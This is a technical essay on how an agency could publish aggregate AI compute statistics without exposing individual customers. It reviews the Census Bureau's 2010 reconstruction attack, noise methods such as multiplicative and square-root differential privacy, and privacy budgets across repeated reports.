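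Ten customers can be grouped into 1,024 possible subsets. Suppose an agency published, for every subset, the number of customers above 100 million GPU-hours, correct to within one. The theorem guarantees that an attacker using those counts would be wrong about at most four customers. But someone who simply guessed that no customer was above 100 million would be wrong only about the three that were. With an industry this small, and an agency that publishes perhaps a dozen figures, the theorem adds little to the danger from ordinary subtraction. It would matter more if officials could run unlimited queries on a database of thousands of customers.

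### The simulated attack on the 2010 census

The Census Bureau tested reconstruction on its own published tables, and later cited the results when it decided to add noise to the 2020 census. The 2010 census produced more than 150 billion statistics, or almost 500 for each US resident. Many described census blocks, the smallest areas in the data, some of which have a single inhabitant. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to rebuild a record of each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

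One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident, and three tables together showed that he was a white, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. For larger blocks, the researchers used integer linear programming to find records that fitted the tables, and calculated how much any two solutions could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fitted when ages above 21 were grouped into bands. An outsider could establish this from public data alone. When the researchers left out two of the 34 sets of tables, the number of people living in such blocks fell to 83 million.

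*A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) points out that the attack reconstructed records the Bureau had already altered by swapping some households between places. The reconstructed records still matched people's original answers in 92% of cases with grouped ages and 47% with exact ages.

Reconstructed records have no names, so to re-identify people, Abowd and colleagues matched the records by block, sex and age to commercial databases from around 2010 that included names. Of the 166 million matches, 68 million (41%) were correct, meaning the census listed that person on that block with the race and ethnicity the attack had inferred. When they instead used accurate ages and addresses from the census itself, 78% of 268 million matches were correct.

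In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected that the Bureau had never checked how many matches would occur by chance. They simulated 10,000 blocks and found that a randomly chosen combination of age and sex matched someone on the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would be right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, close to the 46.5% the Bureau had reported for its reconstruction with exact ages.

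Luck explains much less of the matching in small blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten people, random guesses matched on age and sex only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau's reconstruction matched on all four characteristics just over 20% of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper still thought this was a poor result, and suggested that the reconstruction mostly amounted to guessing exact ages within five-year bands.

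Other critics questioned whether the matches were meaningful. Muralidhar (2022) argued in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions would fit the tables, each assigning different identities. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) gives the example of a block with ten white women aged 22 to 24. Since the Bureau matched names by sex and age, it could have attached any of the ten names to any of the ten records.

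Abowd and colleagues conceded part of the objection about chance. Nationwide, guessing each block's most common race and ethnicity produced 76 million correct matches, more than the attack did. But they replied that such guesses do not breach anyone's confidentiality, because the guesses would work equally well if the person had never answered the census. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, by a critic of the Bureau's claims, also treats such guesses as ordinary statistical inference.

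The better test is therefore people who differ from their neighbors. Abowd and colleagues looked at 3.4 million people who lived on blocks with only one possible reconstruction, were the only person of their sex and age group on the block, and did not share its most common race and ethnicity. With accurate ages and addresses, the attack found a match for 2.4 million of them and was correct for 95% of those matches. Guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity was correct for 2.5%. This also largely answers Muralidhar's objection and the example of the ten women, since nobody else on the block shared these people's sex and age group, and the published tables allowed only one reconstruction of each block.

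With the commercial databases, the attack had the same 95% accuracy but correctly matched far fewer people (560,000). It therefore exposed real information, though about a much smaller group than the early headline figures implied. Insiders ran this test, and *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, found no documented case of an outsider revealing an identified person's answers from decennial census data.

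### What outsiders know about AI companies

A compute table would have far fewer figures than the census, too few to rebuild every customer's record. Solving for the amounts of ten customers, for example, takes at least ten independent equations. But two totals were enough to find A's use, and A is the customer that competitors care about most.

A is also like a resident who differs from the neighbors. The average customer in the invented quarter used 100 million GPU-hours, so guessing the average for A would give a figure 75% too low. An exact figure obtained by subtraction could not be explained by luck. Ruggles and Van Riper also doubted that anyone would bother to attack the census to learn facts that are often available in voter or property records. Competitors and investors have a much stronger motive to estimate A's compute use, and the attack may take them a few minutes.

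They would also start with more information than a census attacker, some of it from securities filings. CoreWeave and Nebius, for example, report what share of their revenue comes from their largest customer. If P did the same and the share was 92%, anyone who had worked out P's total of 434 million GPU-hours could estimate A's use at 399 million, provided A paid about the same price per hour as P's other customers.

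Anthropic's November 2026 filing discloses its commitments to buy computing, but these are in dollars and cover more than one quarter, so a reader can't subtract them from a quarterly table of GPU-hours. Past spending is easier to convert to GPU-hours. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If all of it paid for chips at $2 to $4 an hour, Anthropic used between 2.5 and 5 billion GPU-hours. That range is too wide to reveal much, but official totals could narrow it.

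Chip sales and satellite images help outsiders estimate how many chips a provider has, which limits how many GPU-hours it could have sold. A quarter has about 2,184 hours, so if Q had 175,000 chips, it could have sold at most 382 million GPU-hours. Since P and Q together sold 780 million, an observer could work out, without any disclosure from P, that P sold at least 398 million, which is only 8% below its true figure.

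Some of this information will come out after the agency publishes its table. The agency can't predict exactly what will be disclosed, so it should probably assume that any provider's total may become public.

### Tables that resist subtraction

The table below gives the upper limit that a member of the public could put on A's compute use under each of four designs, in millions of GPU-hours. A actually used 400 million GPU-hours. The table assumes that the public knows which provider each of A, B and C uses.

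| What the agency publishes | Upper limit on A | Upper limit if Q discloses its total | Detail given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total | 1,000 | 654 | Providers and customer sizes |
| National total, divided into customers above and below 100 million | 600 | 554 | Providers |
| National total and R's total | 780 | 434 | P's and Q's totals, and customer sizes |
| National total and R's total, with P's and Q's rounded to the nearest 100 million | 450 | 434 | Exact figures for P and Q, and customer sizes |

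The two designs without provider totals resist subtraction much better. Dividing customers by size gives a regulator's readers useful information about concentration, and Q's disclosure tightens the limit on A only slightly. But the agency has to keep to one boundary. If it published another table divided at 200 million, the upper group would shrink from 800 to 650 million, and the difference would be C's 150 million.

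Even if only a national total is published, anyone can work out P's 434 million by subtraction if Q and R both disclose their totals. Rounding the national total to the nearest 100 million fixes this. Readers would know only that the true total was between 950 and 1,050 million, so P's would be between 384 and 484 million. F could then estimate A's figure only as between 346 and 454 million, a margin of 13.5% on either side, which meets a 10% standard. The rounding error is at most 5%, about what a regulator can tolerate when measuring growth.

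The agency would have to round the figures for the two size groups in the same way, or readers could add them up to recover the exact total. Rounding would also protect A if B and C shared their figures, because they could only narrow A's use to between 350 and 450 million. The loss of accuracy matters most in the figure for smaller customers, where an error of up to 50 million is large compared with a total of 200 million.

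Withholding enough detail to stop subtraction can make statistics useless for some purposes. Abowd and colleagues applied the 1980 census's suppression rules to the tables used to redraw voting districts and found that the rules would have withheld up to 87.7% of the block-level tables. Nobody could have drawn districts from what remained, even though those rules did not include the additional withholding needed to prevent subtraction. Economic Innovation Group's *a new threat to economic data*, written by a former Census Bureau economist, warns that an agency unable to use noise might publish brewery employment only for whole states, leaving a prospective brewer without county figures.

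For compute, the equivalent would be losing every breakdown by provider, and probably by region or nationality as well. The public could still follow the growth of total use and the share held by the largest customers, but could not tell whether the growth was at P, Q or R.

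## Whether noise can protect totals dominated by one customer

Random noise could let an agency publish P's and Q's totals without giving readers exact figures to subtract. But the noise has to be large enough to hide A's use, which is 40% of the national total and almost all of P's.

### The cost of hiding A completely

Suppose the agency wants to publish the national total of 1,000 million GPU-hours at ε = 1, with the customer as the protected unit. To hide A, it must add Laplace noise with a scale of at least 400 million, which has a standard deviation of 566 million. The published total would be within 5% of the true one only about 12% of the time, and negative about 4% of the time. The agency should use even more noise, in case a future customer is larger than A.

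The usual remedy is to cap each customer's contribution. A cap of 50 million GPU-hours cuts the standard deviation of the noise to about 71 million, but A, B, C and D then count for only 50 million each, and the total drops to 320 million. The table below shows other caps, in millions of GPU-hours. The last column combines the noise and the hours the cap removes into one typical (root mean square) error.

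| Cap | Total after capping | Standard deviation of noise | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 320 | 71 | 684 |
| 100 | 500 | 141 | 520 |
| 200 | 750 | 283 | 377 |
| 400 | 1,000 | 566 | 566 |

No cap brings the error below about 375 million, and the agency can't search the data for the best cap without revealing something about A. Capping also hides growth. If A doubled its use, the true total would rise by 40%, but the capped total would not change with any cap of 400 million or less.

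Raising ε to 10 would reduce the noise to about 57 million without lowering the cap. But a published figure could then be 22,000 times as likely with A in the data as without it, so the privacy guarantee would be very weak.

*Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (Seeman, Sexton and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with four retail establishments with 5, 5, 10 and 1,000 employees. A high cap on each establishment's count requires so much noise that it obscures the total, while a low cap leaves out most of the workers. Statisticians have therefore looked for methods that give large companies weaker protection.

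### Multiplicative noise

Three Census Bureau statisticians, Evans, Zayatz and Slanta, proposed the oldest of these methods in 1996. Bockrath and Yorgason (2026), in *Noise Infusion at BEA*, explain how it works:

1. For each company, the agency draws a random percentage and gives it a plus or minus sign with equal probability.
2. It changes the company's figure by that percentage. A draw of −8%, for example, turns 500 into 460.
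3. It adds up the changed figures, using the same changed figure in every table in which the company appears.

The third step keeps the tables consistent and makes subtraction much less useful. If A's draw is +8%, the subtraction that earlier revealed A's exact figure of 400 million would give 432 million.

If the agency typically changes each customer's figure by 10%, the error in A's figure is about 40 million. The error in the national total is about 51 million, or only 5%, because the changes to different customers partly cancel out. P's total includes little else that could cancel A's change, so its error is about 40 million out of 434 million, or about 9%.

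Bockrath and Yorgason found the same pattern in simulations. When 12 companies contributed equally, the average error in the total was about a quarter of the average change to each company's contribution. When one company contributed 2,300 and another 100, the error was 96% of the average change. The method therefore distorts a total most when one company dominates it, which is also when that company most needs protection.

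The method has no mathematical guarantee like that of differential privacy. Agencies usually limit the size of the change, and Seeman and colleagues object that such limits can reveal information with certainty. If competitors know that no change exceeds 15% and find a figure of 432 million for A, they can rule out any true figure below 376 million or above 508 million. Agencies try to prevent this by keeping the limits secret, whereas an agency using differential privacy can publish its whole method.

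### Why the Bureau of Economic Analysis chose multiplicative noise

In April 2026, Bockrath and Yorgason of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) set out the agency's plan to use multiplicative noise for statistics on new foreign investment in the United States. A few large deals dominate many of these totals. BEA had been withholding 45% to 50% of the nonzero figures on investment spending, although only about 14% were unsafe to publish on their own. It withheld the others so that readers couldn't use them to work out the unsafe ones.

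BEA considered newer methods with formal privacy guarantees but decided against them. Bockrath and Yorgason argue that for skewed data, such as company figures, these methods produce useful statistics only if the guarantee is fairly weak. They add that many users don't understand the methods well.

They used the p% rule to decide how much noise was enough. A withheld figure that just meets the rule leaves an attacker with a range of p percent on either side of the truth. They assumed the attacker considers every value in this range equally likely, and required that noise never leave the attacker more confident than such a withheld figure would. BEA keeps its value of p secret. If p were 10, an attacker who guessed the middle of the range would have a 20% chance of being within 2% of the truth, so no more than 20% of the random changes could be smaller than 2%.

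To test the effect on accuracy, they applied noise to past data 500 times. On average, the noise changed spending figures by 4.7% if the p% rule marked them as unsafe and by 1.9% if it did not. BEA's annual updates typically change its figures by about 14%, so the noise would have been a fairly minor source of error. Over eight years of data, it never changed the national spending total by more than 4.5%. A total for ten AI customers would be less accurate, because some of BEA's totals combine thousands of contributions.

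BEA did not carry out the plan. Its *New Foreign Direct Investment in the United States, 2025* (2026) used rounding, grouping and ranges instead, in line with the Commerce Department's ban on noise.

### Weaker guarantees for larger companies

Seeman and colleagues kept a mathematical guarantee but let it weaken for larger companies, an approach they call per-record differential privacy. The agency publishes a formula that gives the privacy loss for a record of any size. A company can use it to calculate its own privacy loss, but outsiders who don't know the company's figure can't.

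The simplest way to do this is to split large records into pieces and protect each piece. If the agency limits each piece to 10 million GPU-hours, J remains a single piece, F becomes three and A becomes 40. Laplace noise with a scale of 10 million then protects each piece at ε = 1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 14 million GPU-hours, or 1.4% of the national total, and the agency doesn't have to cap any customer's contribution to the total.

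However, ε adds up across a customer's pieces, so J gets ε = 1, F gets ε = 3 and A gets ε = 40. At ε = 40, a published figure could be more than 200 quadrillion times as likely with A in the data as without it, so A has practically no formal protection. If the agency added the same noise to P's total, F could typically estimate A's use to within about 4%.

The Census Bureau faced this problem in 2023, when it planned to use per-record differential privacy for *County Business Patterns*, its series on local employment. According to the Bureau's Federal Register notice, *Differential Privacy Methodology for County Business Patterns Data* (2023), the series had used multiplicative noise since its 2007 edition. Each published figure had a letter showing whether the noise had changed it by less than 2%, 2% to 5%, or 5% or more.

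The webinar *New Formal Privacy Methods for Business Populations* (Beckom, Sexton and Caruso, 2023) illustrated per-record differential privacy with three establishments that had 75, 150 and 30,000 employees. With noise added, the published total was 30,200, give or take 37 (a 90% range). Anyone could have estimated the largest establishment's workforce to within about 1%, and someone who knew the other two figures could have come within about 0.2%. Beckom and colleagues acknowledged that very large establishments would "not have adequate protection" from this noise alone.

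The Bureau therefore planned to add a second round of noise in proportion to the first noisy total. In the example, this changed the published figure to 28,500, give or take 4,688. The second round, which had no formal privacy guarantee, provided most of the protection for the establishment that dominated the total.

The second-round noise had a minimum standard deviation of 24% of the total when the total covered one establishment, 20% for five, 10% for 15 and zero for 25 or more. If an agency used the same schedule for AI compute, the minimum for a national total of ten customers would be between 10% and 20%, which is above the error of about 5% needed to measure growth.

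The first round would also have worked poorly with so few contributors. The national compute total has only ten customers, and each provider has three or four. The Bureau measured its privacy loss with ρ (rho), which, like ε, is larger when the guarantee is weaker. It aimed for a standard deviation of 10% or less in 95% of totals with at least 25 establishments, which required a total ρ of about 12. Extending that target to totals with at least ten establishments would have raised ρ to 68, and extending it to all totals would have raised it to about 23,000.

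The Bureau aimed to introduce the new system with its 2022 data. But in April 2026 Bockrath and Yorgason still listed *County Business Patterns* among the products that used multiplicative noise, so the Bureau had apparently not switched. According to *County Business Patterns Methodology*, the Bureau is now evaluating alternatives that would comply with the ban.

### Guarantees that weaken more slowly

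In *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2025), Finley, Caruso and colleagues, several of whom work at the Census Bureau, try to improve the protection of the largest companies. They point out that the privacy loss ρ grows with the square of the number of pieces an establishment is split into. In their example, an establishment with 10,000 workers is split into 1,000 pieces of ten employees each, which makes its privacy loss a million times what it would be if left whole.

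Their methods can let privacy loss grow as slowly as the logarithm of a company's size. In that case, each tenfold increase in size adds a fixed amount to the loss. A is 100 times as large as J, so its loss would be higher by only twice that amount.

The agency can slow the growth by adding noise to a compressed version of a total, such as its logarithm or square root, and then converting the result back into GPU-hours. The same amount of noise on the compressed scale becomes more GPU-hours when the total is large. A therefore gets more protection in P's total than it would from a fixed amount of noise, but the total is less accurate.

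A still gets a weaker guarantee than J. Finley and colleagues argue that this can be acceptable because large companies often have to publish similar information anyway. That is only partly true of AI developers. For instance, OpenAI has disclosed the capacity of its data centers, but that does not reveal how many GPU-hours it used at each provider.

### Blurring the amount with square roots

Webb and colleagues, who tested their method on confidential employment data, think a policy that openly gives some businesses weaker guarantees is hard to defend. Their definition, Gaussian Establishment Differential Privacy, protects a company's amount rather than its presence in the data. Two datasets count as neighbors if they differ in one company's amount, x in one and y in the other, and

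|√x − √y| ≤ γ

The agency chooses γ (gamma), which determines how far apart the amounts x and y can be, and μ (mu), which determines how hard they are to tell apart. Distinguishing x from y is then guaranteed to be at least as hard as deciding whether a single number came from a normal distribution centered on 0 or one centered on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1.

To publish a total, the agency takes its square root, adds normal noise with a standard deviation of γ/μ, squares the result and subtracts (γ/μ)² to correct a small upward bias. The published total then has a standard deviation of about 2 × (γ/μ) × √total. If γ is 0.5 and μ is 1, this is the square root of the total. The table below, in millions of GPU-hours, compares this method with multiplicative noise that typically changes each customer's figure by 10%.

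| Figure | True value | Error with multiplicative noise | Error with square-root noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 400 | ±40 (10%) | ±20 (5%) |
| Customer J | 4 | ±0.4 (10%) | ±2 (50%) |
| P's total | 434 | ±40 (9%) | ±21 (5%) |
| R's total | 220 | ±16 (7%) | ±15 (7%) |
| National total | 1,000 | ±51 (5%) | ±32 (3%) |

These errors are standard deviations, so the published figure will be off by more than the listed error about a third of the time. The agency would not publish A's or J's figure, but those rows show what a competitor could learn by isolating one customer. The national error would also be about ±32 million if the agency added square-root noise to each customer's figure before summing them.

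The guarantee makes it hard to tell whether A used 400 million or 420 million. Suppose a competitor accepts a 5% chance of concluding that A used 420 million when it used 400 million. If A did use 420 million, the competitor would have at most a 26% chance of detecting it.

The method does not hide whether A is in the data. The square root of A's use is 20, or 40 times γ, so distinguishing A's true use from zero could be as easy as distinguishing two normal distributions whose centers are 40 standard deviations apart. A competitor who could isolate A's figure could also easily tell if A's use had halved. Even J's guarantee allows a gap of four standard deviations, but the noise in the national total is about eight times J's use, so the total hides J well in practice.

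Square-root noise resists subtraction better than withholding does. If Q and R disclosed their exact totals, anyone could subtract them from the noisy national total to get a second estimate of P's total. Combining the two estimates would reduce the error only from about 21 million to 17 million. F could then estimate A's use to within about 4%, compared with 1% if the agency had published an exact national total.

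### Tests on employment data

Webb and colleagues tested their method on the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which covers more than 10 million US establishments. To protect those establishments, the Bureau of Labor Statistics withholds about 60% of the series' roughly 3.6 million figures. Webb and colleagues used one state's confidential employment records, with γ = 0.5 and a total μ of about 2.3 across all queries.

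They also tested a second method that bases the noise on the largest contributor instead of the whole total. The agency first adds square-root noise to each establishment's figure and uses the results to calculate an upper limit that each true figure probably doesn't exceed. It then caps each figure at the highest limit in its group, which usually leaves the figures unchanged, and adds noise based on that limit. Unlike the first method, this method lets the agency publish the exact standard deviation of the noise without revealing anything more about the data.

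Both methods gave employment figures within 3% of the true values for all but the smallest groups. The state total was off by 6,198 workers with the first method and by 118 with the second. With the second method, county totals were too low by a median of only 11 workers but an average of more than 4,300, so some counties must have had much larger errors.

The second method would help less with AI compute because A is so large. With μ = 1 for each step, A's upper limit would typically be about 464 million GPU-hours, and the noise in any total that included A would be about 21 million. For the national total, that improves on the first method's 32 million, but it makes no real difference to P's total. The two steps together also weaken the guarantee to μ = 1.4.

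### Whether the square root suits AI companies

The square root gives large companies less protection in percentage terms. In an example from Webb and colleagues with γ = 0.5, the method blurs a workforce of three to a range of 1.5 to 5, but it blurs a workforce of 36,000 by only about 190 people either way. They argue that outsiders can already estimate large workforces fairly precisely. Disneyland Resort reports about 36,000 employees, presumably rounded to the nearest thousand. A survey asking a random sample of local residents where they work would also have a smaller percentage error for a larger employer.

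This argument is weaker for AI compute. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is uncertain by about 27%, while its estimate for SpaceXAI, which had roughly a third as much compute, is uncertain by 10% to 14%. How much a company discloses and how it gets its chips probably affect the uncertainty more than its size does.

An agency could instead use the logarithm, which blurs every company by about the same percentage. Webb and colleagues prefer the square root because a 10% blur hardly protects a small business. A shop with three employees would get a range of 2.7 to 3.3. But in compute statistics, protecting A matters more than protecting J, because competitors care much more about A. To blur A by 10%, the agency would have to double the square-root noise, which would raise the error in the national total to about 63 million. Multiplicative noise blurs A by the same percentage with an error of 51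 million, because it adds less noise for the smaller customers.

### Whether A would accept a 5% blur

A 5% blur would not meet BEA's standard if p were 10. A competitor could have about a 31% chance of estimating A's true use to within 2%, and the standard allows only 20%. Square-root noise would have to blur A's use by about 8% to meet the standard, which would raise the error in the national total to about 5%. The total would then be just accurate enough for measuring growth.

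A might want more protection than that, because even with an 8% blur, its competitors could learn much more than they already know. Suppose they can currently estimate A's use about as accurately as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI's 90% range has a 27% margin, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16%. Blurring A's use by 16% would leave an error of about 8% in the national total with multiplicative noise, or 10% with square-root noise. With errors that large, the agency could no longer measure growth accurately enough.

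So a developer that regards its compute use as a trade secret would have good reason to reject 5% noise in P's total as too little protection. It would have much less reason to object if the agency published only the national total, where the other customers' use already hides A's.

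## What monthly or quarterly reports do to the guarantee

An agency that wants to measure growth has to publish more than one report, and the same few customers will appear in nearly all of them. If each report contains fresh noise, readers can remove much of it by averaging the reports.

In the invented quarter, three customers used more than 100 million GPU-hours. At ε = 1, the noise added to that count in one report has a standard deviation of 1.4. If the true count stays at three, the average of four quarterly reports is typically off by 0.7. The average of sixteen is typically off by 0.35, so rounding it will usually give the exact count.

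Reusing the same noise in every report would prevent averaging, but it would expose changes. If the published count rose from 4.2 to 5.2, readers would know that the true count had risen by exactly one. Reused multiplicative noise has the same weakness. If the agency raised A's figure by the same 8% every quarter, anyone who isolated that figure would learn A's exact growth rate. If A ever disclosed its true use for one quarter, they could also calculate its true use for every other quarter.

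### How privacy losses add up

Privacy losses add across releases, a rule called basic composition. If one release satisfies differential privacy at ε₁ and another at ε₂, publishing both gives at worst ε₁ + ε₂. NIST (2023) gives the example of ten analyses at ε = 0.1, which total ε = 1. For a customer who appears in four quarterly reports at ε = 1 each, the guarantee weakens to ε = 4. A competitor who began with a 50% belief that A was in the data could become up to 98% certain, compared with 73% after one report.

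To prevent this, the agency can set a privacy budget, which limits the total privacy loss from all its releases, and divide it among the reports. With ε = 1 for the year, each of four quarterly reports gets ε = 0.25. The noise in each report grows in proportion to the number of reports. Its standard deviation is 5.7 with four reports and 17 with twelve, both larger than the true count of three. Averaging the four quarterly figures reduces the standard deviation to 2.8, which is still twice that of a single annual report.

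If the agency sets a privacy budget of ε = 1 for all time and uses 0.25 a quarter, it has to stop publishing after a year. It could instead use half of what remains each quarter and never run out, but the noise would double with every report. By the eighth quarter, the standard deviation would be about 360.

Simple addition is often too pessimistic, because the noise in one report may point a competitor toward the right conclusion and the noise in the next may point away from it. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, developed a way of accounting for this called zero-concentrated differential privacy. It measures the loss with ρ, the quantity the Census Bureau used for its business data. Normally distributed (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation σ, added to a statistic with sensitivity Δ, costs

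ρ = Δ² / (2σ²)

and the values of ρ add up across reports. If the agency divides a total of ρ equally among T reports of a count with a sensitivity of 1, the noise in each report has a standard deviation of √(T/2ρ). With ρ = 0.5, this is simply √T.

| Number of reports | Standard deviation of noise in each, with ε = 1 in total | Standard deviation of noise in each, with ρ = 0.5 in total |
|---|---|---|
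| 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 17 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 57 | 6.3 |

With Gaussian noise, reporting more often doesn't make the long-run average less accurate. If four quarterly counts each have an error of 2, their average has an error of 1, the same as one annual report.

However, the two columns do not give the same protection. Bun and Steinke show that any release with ε = 1 also satisfies ρ = 0.5, but the reverse is false. With Gaussian noise at ρ = 0.5, a published result has about a 31% chance of exceeding the 2.7-fold limit that ε = 1 sets. By their conversion formula, ρ = 0.5 corresponds to an ε of about 5.8, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of a larger loss. Some of the improvement in the table therefore comes from accepting a weaker guarantee.

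### Counting over time with a binary tree

Some statistics are running totals, such as the number of large training runs since the agency began counting. A run that began in the first quarter is counted in every later total. If the agency adds fresh noise to each of eight quarterly totals and wants to protect each run at ε = 1 overall, each total needs noise with a standard deviation of 11.3.

A better method for long series is the binary tree. Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, introduced it, as did Chan, Shi and Song independently. For eight quarters, the agency calculates 15 sums:

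- eight sums of one quarter each
- four sums of two quarters each (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8)
- two sums of four quarters each (1–4 and 5–8)
- one sum of all eight quarters.

Each run falls in four of these sums, one from each line, so each sum gets a quarter of the budget and noise with a standard deviation of 5.7. To publish the total after seven quarters, the agency adds the noisy sums for quarters 1–4, 5–6 and 7. Their errors are independent, so the total's error has a standard deviation of 9.8. After eight quarters the agency needs only one sum, and the standard deviation is 5.7.

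For a series this short, the agency would do better with a much simpler method, adding noise once to each quarter's count of new runs and summing the noisy counts. Each run appears in only one quarterly count, so the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 1.4, and the error in the total after eight quarters is 4.0. This error grows with the square root of the number of reports, while the tree's grows much more slowly, with a power of the logarithm. But the tree's worst-case error becomes the smaller one only after about a thousand reports with Laplace noise (roughly three years of daily reports or 250 years of quarterly ones), or about 30 reports with Gaussian noise.

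Newer methods replace the tree with other weighted sums, chosen so that the noise in successive reports is correlated and partly cancels. Fichtenberger, Henzinger and Upadhyay (2022) gave explicit weights and calculated the exact size of the error bound. Arkhipov and Kalinin (2026), in *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization*, reduced the typical error on long series to about a fifth of the binary tree's.

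Further improvements will probably be of the same kind, because no method can make the worst error in a long series grow more slowly than the tree's. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) proves this limit, which holds even if an agency waits until it has all the data before publishing anything.

The agency can also keep a running total of customers above 100 million GPU-hours by recording only those who cross the threshold each quarter. If A crosses it once and stays above, A affects one quarterly entry instead of every report. Assuming no customer crosses more than once, the agency could protect a customer's entire history at ε = 1 with an error of 4.0 after eight quarters, compared with 11.3 if it added separate noise to each count. *Improved Accuracy for Private Continual Cardinality Estimation in Fully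 Dynamic Streams* (2026) develops correlated noise for a similar problem, counting distinct users who can join and leave. Recording crossings is less useful if customers hover around the threshold, because the noise has to grow with the number of crossings the agency allows. It doesn't help with GPU-hours, because nearly every customer's use changes every quarter.

### Protecting one quarter or a customer's whole history

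Dwork and colleagues distinguished event-level privacy, which hides a single event, from user-level privacy, which hides everything a person ever does. They thought event-level privacy was enough for a website where people check once whether they might have flu, but not for a search engine that people use repeatedly. AI developers are much more like the search engine's users. If the agency protects each customer-quarter at ε = 1, it can publish indefinitely with noise of 1.4, but A's total privacy loss rises by one every quarter.

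An endless series of reports cannot protect a customer for all time and remain useful. Kellaris, Papadopoulos and colleagues point out in *Differentially Private Event Sequences over Infinite Streams* that this protection would require unlimited noise. They proposed protecting everything a customer does within any window of w consecutive reports. With quarterly reports and w = 4, the privacy losses from any four reports in a row must add up to no more than ε. If ε = 1 and the agency allows a loss of 0.25 each quarter, the noise in the count stays at 5.7 for as long as the series lasts.

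A sliding window is stricter than a budget that resets on January 1. With an annual reset, the agency could use its whole budget in the fourth quarter and the next year's in the following quarter, so a training run that spanned the new year would have a guarantee of ε = 2. Kellaris and colleagues note that each fixed window must be limited to half the budget to rule this out. The problem doesn't arise if the agency uses the same amount every quarter.

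The agency can also try to save privacy budget by republishing the old figure when little has changed, but it has to check for changes privately, which uses half the budget. For a single count with ε = 1 and w = 4, the noise in each check has a standard deviation of 11.3, so the agency would almost never notice a change from three customers to four. The check works much better on tables with hundreds of counts, because it averages the changes across all of them.

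A window also leaves long-lasting facts exposed. After ten years of quarterly reports, a customer who was always above the threshold has a total privacy loss of ε = 10, even though its loss in any single year was at most 1. That may be acceptable for compute, since a developer's use several years ago reveals little about its current plans, but the window would not hide the fact that a company has been among the largest users for a decade.

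The agency could give some customers more protection than others. *Infinite Stream Estimation under Personalized w-Event Privacy* (Du, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) develops methods that let users have different requirements, so A could ask for a longer window than J. Bairaktari and colleagues also mention work on guarantees that weaken gradually as data ages.

### How Wikimedia and Apple set their budgets

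The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes noisy daily counts of how many people in each country viewed each page. Adeleye, Berghel and colleagues (2023) explain in *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees* that the privacy guarantee covers one user for one day. Each device marks at most ten page views a day for counting. Each day's release uses ρ = 0.015 of the privacy budget, which is roughly ε = 1 with a one-in-ten-million allowance for larger losses, and the budget resets the next day.

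Someone who uses Wikipedia every day for a year would have a total ρ of about 5.5, which converts to an ε of about 24. Adeleye and colleagues acknowledge that the data could reveal over time that someone regularly viewed the same page from the same country. They chose conservative settings partly for this reason, and left out some countries. They also say almost all other long-running uses of differential privacy have a daily unit.

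Wikimedia had a good reason not to track privacy losses across days. It avoids giving readers persistent identifiers, so it cannot tell whether page views on different days came from the same person. An agency compiling compute statistics could not use this justification, because a cloud provider knows which customers return each quarter.

Wikimedia's counts are also much larger. According to *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025), a study of people who work with the data, the country figures include only pages with a noisy count of at least 90, which no count of AI developers would come close to. Wikimedia's settings imply noise with a standard deviation of about 18 views, at most about a fifth of any published country figure.

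Apple's early use of differential privacy drew more criticism. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang, Korolova and colleagues, 2017) examined the software that collected information such as which emojis people typed. Each item a computer sent to Apple added ε = 1 or 2 to the privacy loss, but the settings allowed a total of up to ε = 16 a day across four features. One feature appeared not to work on Macs yet, so the actual maximum was ε = 6 a day.

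Apple renewed this budget every day, and any unused part rolled over. Someone who typed no emojis for 20 days could therefore use much of the saved budget in a day or two. At 6 a day, the limit after a year would be about 2,190, which is far too high to be a meaningful guarantee. Tang and colleagues also criticized Apple for not disclosing the settings, which they had to work out from the software. Apple removed user identifiers from the reports, which makes them harder to combine, but that safeguard would be weak for compute statistics because readers already know who the main customers are.

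### How often to report

More frequent reports leave less time for growth between them and require more noise in each to keep the same yearly guarantee. Suppose noise of 5% in the national total is enough to protect customers in a single annual report, and use grows 3.3-fold a year, in line with the estimated growth in available capacity. With Gaussian noise and the same total ρ for the year, the results would be as follows.

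| Interval | Usual rise between reports | Noise in each total | Error in measured rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 230% | 5% | 23 percentage points |
| Quarter | 35% | 10% | 19 percentage points |
| Month | 10% | 17% | 27 percentage points |

In monthly reports, the noise would be much larger than the growth, so the published total would often fall when true use had risen, and officials might waste time looking for an explanation. Annual reports would measure growth very accurately, but public estimates already cover long-run growth, and an annual report could show a sudden change as much as a year late.

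Quarterly reports are the best compromise for the national total. If officials investigated whenever the measured rise exceeded 60%, they would catch about nine in ten quarters in which use had doubled and mistakenly investigate about one in ten ordinary quarters. They could also add four quarterly totals to get an annual figure with an error of about 5%.

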